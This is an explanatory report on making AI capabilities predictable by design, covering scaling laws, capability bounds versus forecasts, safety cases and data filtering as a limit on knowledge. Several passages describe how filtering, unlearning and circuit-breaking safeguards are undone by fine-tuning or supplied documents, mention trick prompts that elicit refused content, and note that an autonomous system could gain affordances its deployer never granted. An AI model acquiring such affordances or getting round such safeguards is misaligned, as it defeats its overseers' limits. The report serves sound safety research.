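# Designing AI systems whose capabilities are predictable by construction

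## What it means for capabilities to be predictable by construction

An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do when someone competent tries to make it do them, whether or not it normally does. They are predictable by construction when an engineer can derive limits on them from the design, before anyone builds or runs the system. This matters to people who must approve or depend on a system they cannot test exhaustively, and to anyone deciding whether to train one.

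In most forecasts, developers instead train a model, measure its performance and extrapolate to the next model, often using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the performance of earlier models. They do this because nobody writes down a large model's abilities in advance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that developers discover after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls the arrival of new capabilities "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

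### How developers make and run a current system

The core of a system such as ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers (the weights). It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a score for every token that could come next. Ordinary software uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so a page of text takes several hundred forward passes.

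Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token better. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Neither stage starts from a list of the abilities that the finished model should have. Pretraining alone doesn't determine those abilities either, since by early 2026 improvements came increasingly from refinement after pretraining, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Many models now produce a chain of thought, which is text a model writes to itself while working towards an answer. This text also serves as working memory, because each new token goes back in as input.

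A model alone only returns text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model, passes it information and carries out the actions it proposes. The functions the scaffold offers, such as searching the web or running code, are the model's tools. When the scaffold repeatedly carries out an action, returns the result and prompts the model for the next one, the model and scaffold together can serve as an agent, a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome.

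In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues treat the larger system that contains the model as the thing to evaluate, because a model with no skill at cyberattacks may acquire some if its system prompt includes the manual for a piece of attack software.

### Capability, propensity, affordance and elicitation

Four terms recur throughout the subject: capability, propensity, affordance and elicitation. A capability is something a system can do, whether or not it is doing it. A cook who knows how to make a soufflé has that capability even on days when nobody orders one. A propensity is what a system tends to do when left to its usual behaviour, as when the same cook nearly always makes omelettes. An affordance is an action open to a system through its tools, permissions and connections, as baking is for a cook with an oven. Elicitation is the effort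 to draw out a system's best performance. A fair judge would supply a recipe, fresh eggs and several attempts before deciding that the cook cannot make a soufflé. For an AI system, elicitation means better prompts, fine-tuning (further training on the task in question), added tools and more computation.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its propensities and affordances. Some language models refuse to write harmful material but write it when a user finds the right trick prompt, so their refusals reflect a propensity, not a missing capability. A model that could browse the web but has no internet connection lacks only the affordance. They also separate what a system can do with its present affordances from what it can do by using them to obtain others. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it can find a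 calculator. A designer who checks only the tools a system is given will therefore miss what it can do with tools it finds.

Capability and propensity also call for different mathematics. Test theory commonly gives the probability that a subject with capability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how sharply success rises around b. More capability never lowers P. With a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little, so Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves:

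P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, success is likely only while θ lies between the limits L and U, and A scales the peak to 1. Suppose a system must choose between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to failure, but if the blue pot holds $200, the preference has to be much stronger. Across six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. Predicting what a system will do therefore requires both quantities, whereas a limit on what it can do must hold at every value of the propensity.

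Documents differ in what they mean by "capability" and "affordance". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a governance framework from Singapore, counts an agent's ability to run code as a capability and its components and design as affordances. Elicitation now has a role in European regulation. Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which accompanies the EU's AI Act, commit to eliciting a model's capabilities at least as well as a relevant misuser could, with tools and scaffolds that match the expected use.

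### Forecasts, bounds and claims about propensity

People often confuse three kinds of claim about an AI system:

- A capability forecast is a prediction, made in advance and with a range, of how well a system will do on stated tasks: "it will score 60 to 70% on these tasks."
- A capability bound is a stated upper limit on what a system can do, however well someone uses it: "it cannot do X with these tools and budgets."
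- A claim about propensity concerns what the system tends to do: "it will not try to do X."

Forecasts, bounds and claims about propensity describe different quantities. If s(u) is the probability that the system completes task X when someone uses it in manner u, where u covers the prompts, the number of attempts and anything else that the tools and budgets allow, then a forecast gives a range for s(u) at one stated u. A bound gives an upper limit on s(u) over every permitted u. A claim about propensity describes how often the system attempts X in ordinary use and does not involve s(u).

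Suppose a language model works as an invoice clerk inside a scaffold, and its only tool files payment requests. The scaffold rejects any request above €500 and stops after 20 requests a day, so the clerk cannot request more than 500 × 20 = €10,000 in a day. That bound holds for any model, prompt or training, and nobody has to look inside the network to establish it. But the design doesn't predict how many invoices the clerk will handle correctly, which depends on the model. It also doesn't ensure good propensities, since a badly trained model could file 20 requests for fake invoices every day and stay within the bound. If a developer instead trained the model thoroughly to reject suspicious invoices and gave it free use of the bank account, the training would be some evidence about propensity, but there would be no useful bound on how much the model could pay out.

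The distinction appears throughout the literature on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inability (the system cannot do X even without safeguards), control (it cannot do X given the existing safeguards) and trustworthiness (it will behave well even if it could do X). Inability and control arguments both assert bounds, under different assumptions about what surrounds the model. The clerk's spending cap is an example of control. Trustworthiness arguments concern propensity.

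Tests support forecasts much more directly than they support bounds. Each test measures s(u) for a manner of use that the testers thought of, and the true maximum may occur under one they missed. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how testing could close that gap. A red team, made up of specialists who play the attacker, identifies strategies an unrestricted system could use to cause unacceptable outcomes, and designs proxy tasks that any system capable of carrying out these strategies should be able to do. The developer must then show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities. The system must also stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment, and the red team must be about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system itself. These conditions are hard to establish, and the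 last gets harder as systems improve.

Design can avoid some of this. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) is mostly about tests, but it says in a footnote that an inability argument could in theory rest on understanding the system instead. If the design rules out X, then the maximum over u is low whether or not anyone has found the best u.

A forecast can be right on average and still be of little use if it doesn't identify the conditions under which the system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, so a passenger could judge the risk before setting out. For two others, the failures follow no simple pattern in either the road's curves or the fog.

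### What a usable claim has to state

Nobody can check a claim that a system cannot do X without more detail. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists the details that identify the system being evaluated: its name and version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, how the evaluator accesses it, its settings, its tools, and its token or query budget. A claim about a design needs the same details, plus the task, a probability, the assumed elicitation effort, and the conditions that would void the claim. Here are a bound and a forecast for the invoice clerk, with invented figures.

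| Element | Bound | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| System | Any model inside this version of the scaffold | One named model and version, with fixed instructions, inside this version of the scaffold |
| Tools | One function that files payment requests | The same |
| Budgets | €500 per request, 20 requests a day | The same, plus 2,000 tokens per invoice |
| Task | Request more than €10,000 in a day | Record supplier, amount and date correctly on 1,000 new invoices |
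| Probability | Zero, if the scaffold runs as written | 85 to 92% correct, with 90% confidence |
| Elicitation | Any prompt and any retraining | Standard instructions, one attempt per invoice |
| Void if | Someone changes the cap, starts a second copy, or opens another route to the payment system | The model, the instructions or the mix of invoices changes |

The zero in the bound is only as good as the scaffold's code, and the entry about a second copy is easy to forget.

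A claim of inability that rests on tests has to account for small probabilities of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) works out what 128 failures in 128 attempts would establish. If the true chance of success per attempt is p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^128, which falls to about 5% when p is 3/128, or 2.3%. The failures are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a success rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have about a 90% chance of producing at least one right answer, which is enough for someone who can recognise it on sight. Whether a claim of inability is true therefore depends on how many attempts it covers.

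Averages can also hide how consistently a model succeeds. If a model makes four attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeds 24 times out of 40, it may have solved six tasks every time, or nine tasks two or three times each. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these cases by reporting a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once, and a floor, the share that it solves on every attempt. In the first case both are 60%, while in the second the ceiling is 90% and the floor is zero. The ceiling matters to someone worried about what a system might do, and the floor to an employer who needs the work done every time.

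The last row of the table lists defeaters, the safety engineering term for reasons why a claim might fail. One that often applies to AI is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model a capability for stealth that it lacked when evaluators tested it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists this as an open item. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Bounds that come from design also have defeaters. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* warns that a highly autonomous system could gain affordances that its deployer never meant to grant, which would undermine any bound that depends on the system lacking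 a tool.

### Where a derived limit can come from

The load rating of a bridge is a good example of derivation. An engineer knows the strength of each beam and joint, calculates the load at which the weakest would give way, and sets the rating some distance below that. Once the bridge is finished, the engineer may park loaded lorries on it to check the rating already calculated from the design.

The comparison fails for trained networks because nobody designs their parts to a specification. A developer chooses the number and width of the layers, but training sets the weights, and no handbook lists how much a particular weight contributes to skill at chemistry. Lee and colleagues add that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas an AI application may depend on a model that its supplier updates without notice. They also note that prompts and tools alter a model's behaviour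 so much that nobody can assess its safety apart from the system around it.

The designer of an AI system still specifies what data goes into training, which tools the scaffold offers, how much computation happens in each step, and how the parts connect. A restriction on any of these might imply a limit on what the system can do.

This report reviews the record of forecasting for unrestricted designs, then discusses the four restrictions: narrow training, limited tools, bounded computation per step and modular structure. It then describes three complete design proposals. The first replaces a single general agent with many AI services, each of which delivers a bounded result for a given task with bounded resources in bounded time. The second is to build predictors that are not agents, such as Scientist AI from the research organisation LawZero, which aims for high intelligence while limiting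 affordances and goal-directedness. The third is to build systems with a mathematical proof of some stated property. The report ends with methods for testing forecasts based on design, and with what a developer gives up by adopting these restrictions when its competitors do not.

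## How well capabilities can be forecast when the design is unrestricted

Restricting a design makes sense only if the resulting limits are more reliable than the forecasts developers can make without restrictions. Developers usually make those forecasts in two steps. They first use the planned amount of training computation to predict a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it will predict unseen text. They then use the loss to predict performance on tasks. The first step works well as long as the training method stays the same. The second has been much less reliable, and the growth of reinforcement learning has made it harder.

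### From computation to loss

Developers measure loss on text that was not in the training data, using the probability p that the model assigned to each token that came next. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model receives "I really like" and p is the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over all the tokens. It would be 0.69 if p were always 0.5, and zero for a perfect predictor.

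Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters (the adjustable weights) and training text. A common form of the scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict all of what people write. A and B set the size of the penalties for a small model and for too little text, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those penalties shrink. Developers estimate all five constants from models they have already trained. The computation C, counted in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP), is roughly 6ND. If a developer divides it well between parameters and text, the law becomes

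L(C) = E + kC^(−γ)

with k and γ as constants. If γ is 0.05, ten times the computation removes about 11% of the loss above E, and a hundred times removes about 21%.

On logarithmic axes, the part of the loss above E forms a straight line. According to *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, the line holds over many orders of magnitude, so leading developers fit it to a set of small models, use the fit to choose a large model, and then commit a year of computing time to it. The constants apply to only one recipe, so a developer who changes the mix of data or the training algorithm has to fit them again. The formula also has no term for any task, so it cannot be used to predict whether a model with a loss of 0.8 will be able to write a working exploit.

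### From loss to test scores

In the early 2020s, researchers found that scores on some tests stayed near chance as models grew and then rose abruptly. They called abilities that appeared this way emergent. This was worrying because tests on small models might give no sign of what a large one could do.

Other researchers replied that the scoring method produced many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p. The chance of a correct answer is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady progress on single tokens looks like a sudden jump in ability. Small tests exaggerate the effect, since a model with a 0.1% success rate will probably score zero on 100 questions.

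This explains the jumps but doesn't make them easy to forecast. People who use a model need whole answers, and a small error in estimating p becomes a large one in p^10. A forecaster who expects p to be between 0.93 and 0.97 can only predict a score between 48% and 74%.

Multiple-choice tests avoid long answers, but their scores are also hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely models' results followed the amount of computation used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they divided the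 correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, as scoring such tests requires. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

The wrong options make accuracy on multiple-choice questions hard to forecast. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the best wrong one 0.08. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.22. The probability of the correct option has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the model now gets the question wrong. A forecaster would need to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, didn't solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong options.

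Schaeffer and colleagues cite two partial remedies. Du and colleagues claimed that task performance becomes predictable once loss falls below a certain threshold, and Gadre and colleagues claimed that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than single tasks do. Neither helps much with forecasting a single dangerous ability. If a threshold exists, small models whose loss is still above it provide no evidence about that ability, and an average can rise smoothly however that ability changes.

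### Predicting the best score for a given budget

Another approach leaves loss out and predicts scores directly from computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 7,000 model checkpoints and six benchmarks. Rather than predict the average score, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of models built with a given amount of pretraining computation fail to exceed. Their curve is

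q(z) = y₀ + H · σ(a + bz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the computation, σ is the S-shaped function from the previous section, y₀ is the lowest value, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. To place the curve near the top of the scores, the fitting procedure penalises a boundary that is too low about 49 times as heavily as one that is too high. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

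They then fitted the curve to open-weight models from one period and tested it on models from the following three months. If the curve were exactly right, 98% of the new models would score on or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, more new models than expected scored above the curve, especially in the earliest comparison.

Only 2% of models should be above the boundary, so a miss of two points in the wrong direction doubles that share. The average miss across all the benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. Zhang and colleagues also tested only amounts of computation that the earlier models had already covered. They showed that the relationship often lasts for another three months, which is useful to a company choosing the size of a model, but a laboratory training the largest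 model yet needs a forecast for an amount of computation that nobody has tried.

By definition, a capability boundary allows 2% of models to exceed it, and a new training method could move the whole curve, so the boundary does not guarantee a maximum. Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect of later training depends on the task. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions.

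### The case for loss as a measure of capability

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, which laboratories rarely do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should all adopt this measure. He says that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. A predictor is also a compressor, because a token to which it assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 nats per token therefore reduces storage from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token.

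Loss is an attractive measure of capability because it is continuous and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. A METR employee, in a comment quoted by thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that loss reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of computation doesn't capture. Raschka notes that loss correlates remarkably well with how capable models seem in practice, even though it measures prediction rather than success at tasks.

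Pachocki also linked abilities to specific levels of loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

OpenAI identified the mathematics level only after the results had arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's statement about 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction, but it specifies no task, probability or level of elicitation effort, so nobody could later mark it right or wrong. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and adds that current methods tend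 to improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A forecaster who relies on benchmarks will therefore have the least evidence about the abilities that are hardest to measure.

### Models with the same loss and different capabilities

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, does not affect this measurement.

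Kaplan compared loss with scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses. Like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, it puts results from many tests on one scale. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news site's summary of the post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
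| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and the loss figure does not include any gain from that training. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3.

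A forecast from loss would have greatly underestimated o3. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher, or about 0.36 points for each 0.001 of loss. At that rate, o3, whose loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, should have scored less than one point higher than GPT-4o, but it scored 22 points higher. A line through two models is a crude forecasting method, but even a refined version could not predict different scores for GPT-4o and o1, because their losses are equal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with almost no change in loss, while the same gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came with a large drop in loss.

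Loss still matters in these figures. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is one of OpenAI's reasoning models, the one with the lower loss was more capable. But capability depends on at least three things: the loss after pretraining, the amount and kind of later training, and the computation and tools available when the model runs. A forecast based on loss alone works only if the other two stay fixed or change in a known way. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's measured perplexity, so perplexity also doesn't capture what a model gains by writing out its reasoning.

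Comparisons between companies are even harder. oaoage reports that each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their loss curves are comparable. Developers can also change the measured loss by organising training or formatting the test differently. Kaplan raised these objections to using loss as the basis for an agreed limit on development, but they apply equally to forecasting with it.

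### The break in the trend in 2026

Recent data has also contradicted forecasts of loss itself. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the results. In the best fit, loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

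The difference between the old and new rates has a large effect on any forecast date. Going from GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 to about 0.76, where the groundbreaking mathematics began, takes six and a half years at the old rate and about eleven months at the new one. From 0.76, the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities is roughly three years away at the old rate and five or six months away at the new one.

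A scaling law gives no reason to expect such a break. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. For example, if the loss starts 0.40 above E and that gap shrinks by 10% a year, the first three yearly falls are 0.040, 0.036 and 0.032. Unless the measurements are wrong, a sevenfold acceleration therefore requires either much faster growth in computation or a better recipe with new constants. The law for a fixed recipe could still be correct in either case. However, OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the break came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

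Measurement problems may explain part of the break. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are, and the slow early trend would look slower than it was. This could not explain the steep fall among the newest models unless OpenAI had changed tokenisers again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

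This was not the first break. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a year in which laboratories had released surprisingly strong small models but no dramatically better large ones. OpenAI's data fits that account, showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet according to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A forecaster who looked only at loss would have missed that speedup, and one who concluded by late 2025 that pretraining had stalled would then have missed the acceleration of 2026.

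Whether a break appears can also depend on the test. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found none in one of them, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which may be why progress on this index followed a single straight line.

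Breaks like these make forecast ranges less reliable. Forecasters usually base a range on how widely past results scatter around the fitted line, but that scatter doesn't show whether the slope will change. To allow for a change, they would have to estimate how often breaks occur and how large they are from perhaps two examples. If a forecaster in early 2026 had given a sevenfold acceleration a 25% chance, a 90% range for the next year's fall in loss would have had to run from about 0.02 to 0.16, which is too wide to plan around. The invoice clerk's limit of €10,000 a day holds for any model, so neither break would have changed it.

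## Restricting what a system learns: narrow specialist models

The invoice clerk's limit comes from the code around the model. A developer may also want to limit the model itself, so that it lacks the knowledge a forbidden task requires. The obvious way is to control its training data. A model trained without chemistry texts should be bad at chemistry, and its developer can predict this before training begins.

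Developers make such specialists in four main ways. They can train a model on only one domain, or on a general training set with the unwanted topics filtered out. If they already have a general model, they can reduce it to one skill by distillation (training a new, usually smaller model to imitate its outputs on chosen material) or by pruning (deleting the parts that matter least to that skill). They can also try to remove particular knowledge from the general model, which researchers call unlearning.

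| Method | What speaks for it | Forecast it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one domain | The developer controls everything that goes in, and can often use a narrow input and output format | How strong the system will be in its domain |
| Filter a general training set | The model stays broadly useful and never learns most of the unwanted material | Poor performance on the missing topic without outside help, up to a tested amount of retraining |
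| Distil or prune a general model | It can need less data than training from scratch | How well the small model will do its chosen task, but little about what else it can do |
| Unlearn afterwards | It works on a finished model and costs little | Poor performance on the topic under ordinary prompting, but usually not after retraining |

### Forecasting how strong a specialist will be

Training on one domain has produced some very clean forecasts. The best example is now history. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves by playing against itself. Jones rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, setting perfect play at zero. Between random and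 perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of computation was roughly

Elo = 510 log₁₀C − 430n − 4400

where C is the training computation in FLOP and n is the width of the board. Doubling the computation adds about 150 points, enough to win about two games in three. Setting Elo to zero gives the computation needed for perfect play, which is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP on a 9×9 board and rises sevenfold with each increase in width. Jones also found that results from small boards predicted those on larger ones, with an error that fell exponentially as the fit included more board sizes. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

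Hex is an unusually easy case because it has one measure of success and its rules set a maximum level of play. Jones cautioned that the smooth scaling might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. General models have since overtaken specialists in many other fields.

A Hex network also has a narrow output format. It returns only a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, so it could not write an email, whatever its training data contained.

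### Abilities that nobody planned

Narrow training can still produce skills that developers never aimed for. In an early case, researchers trained protein language models to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. The models also learned to encode which parts of a protein lie close together once it folds, although the training data contained no structures.

Evo 2, a language model for DNA, is a more surprising example. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, it was trained to predict the next letter in genome sequences from all domains of life. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave it puzzles unrelated to biology, each with a hidden rule for turning one string of eight bits into another. For example, the rule "invert every bit, then set the left half to zero" turns 01011100 into 00000011. The researchers wrote the zeros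 and ones as randomly chosen DNA letters, put up to 128 solved examples in the prompt, and asked the model to solve a new one.

With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 got more than 40% of the answers exactly right, well above the score from always giving the most common answer in the examples. Qwen3-14B, a text model trained with a similar amount of computation, got close to 35% right, though Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may have favoured Evo 2. The experiment also weakens the case for limiting a model's capabilities through its format alone, because Evo 2 can output only DNA letters, yet users can encode other problems in those letters.

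Evo 2's makers also tried to keep it from learning about viruses that infect humans by excluding them from the training data. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that prompts for such viruses produced only random DNA, but this showed only that ordinary prompting failed. In later tests, further training on the missing kind of data restored some of the model's predictive ability. Other tests used probing, which looks for information inside a network that its normal outputs don't reveal. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes how probing can bring out knowledge that persists despite the filtering.

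Examples in the prompt can also fill a gap in what a model has learned. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, which contains no computer code. They tested models of this kind on Python problems, with a few sample programs in each prompt and 100 attempts per problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, all with one-line programs or slight changes to the samples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. These models did far worse than models trained on the modern web, but they improved slowly with size.

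Other gaps in training data have had clearer effects. One AI weather model, trained without the strongest tropical cyclones, could not forecast Category 5 storms, according to a study cited in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026). *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on cyclones, which are rare in weather data. The best model predicted a storm's position better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, as did the data from its first stage of training. Scarce or biased data can therefore weaken one ability and leave a closely related one intact, and a designer may not know in advance which will suffer.

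### Filtering a topic out of a general model

Most developers want a model that is broadly useful but ignorant of a few dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could produce one. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and tried to keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They measured success with a public test of related but relatively harmless knowledge.

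Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. The strong version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main training set and 9.36% from the smaller set used in the last stage of training. A weaker version gave flagged documents in that last stage to a small classifier that judged whether each was really about the unwanted topic, and removed only 4.96% of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

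O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the biology test before they could trust its results, because choosing the longest of the four options was right 46% of the time. A model could therefore score well without any knowledge of biology. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a second test, which presented each option separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. They showed no visible loss of general ability.

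The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

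That is strong evidence that casual retraining would fail, but not that the limit is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 10,000 steps, which took them only about 17 hours on two chips, can probably run more. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the test and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also weak by current standards and had not been trained to follow instructions, and a better attack might have recovered more.

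Users can also get around filtering more easily, by putting the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the right abstract, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract this way, but every safeguard they tested failed when they combined fine-tuning with a supplied abstract. Filtering therefore doesn't limit what a model can do when users can supply relevant documents.

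O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which don't depend on particular facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering appears more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

### Filtering single tokens

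Deleting whole documents discards useful text and still misses stray passages in the documents that are kept. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. To avoid these problems, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and training either ignored them when adjusting the weights or replaced them with a placeholder.

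They expressed the effect as a slowdown in computation. If a filtered model trained with computation C has the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with C′, the slowdown is C/C′. Suppose both losses follow power laws, with exponent γ for unfiltered models and γ′ for filtered ones. The slowdown then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − γ′/γ)

Filtering made the exponent smaller, so the slowdown increased with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size trained, the slowdown was about 30-fold for filtering documents and over 7,000-fold for replacing tokens. The models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the larger figure probably depends on extending the unfiltered curve below its smallest model. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their performance in biology fell only slightly.

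Rathi and Radford also compared how quickly models could relearn medicine after filtering and after RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal response to unwanted text towards a random pattern. At the largest model size, the model trained with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered one.

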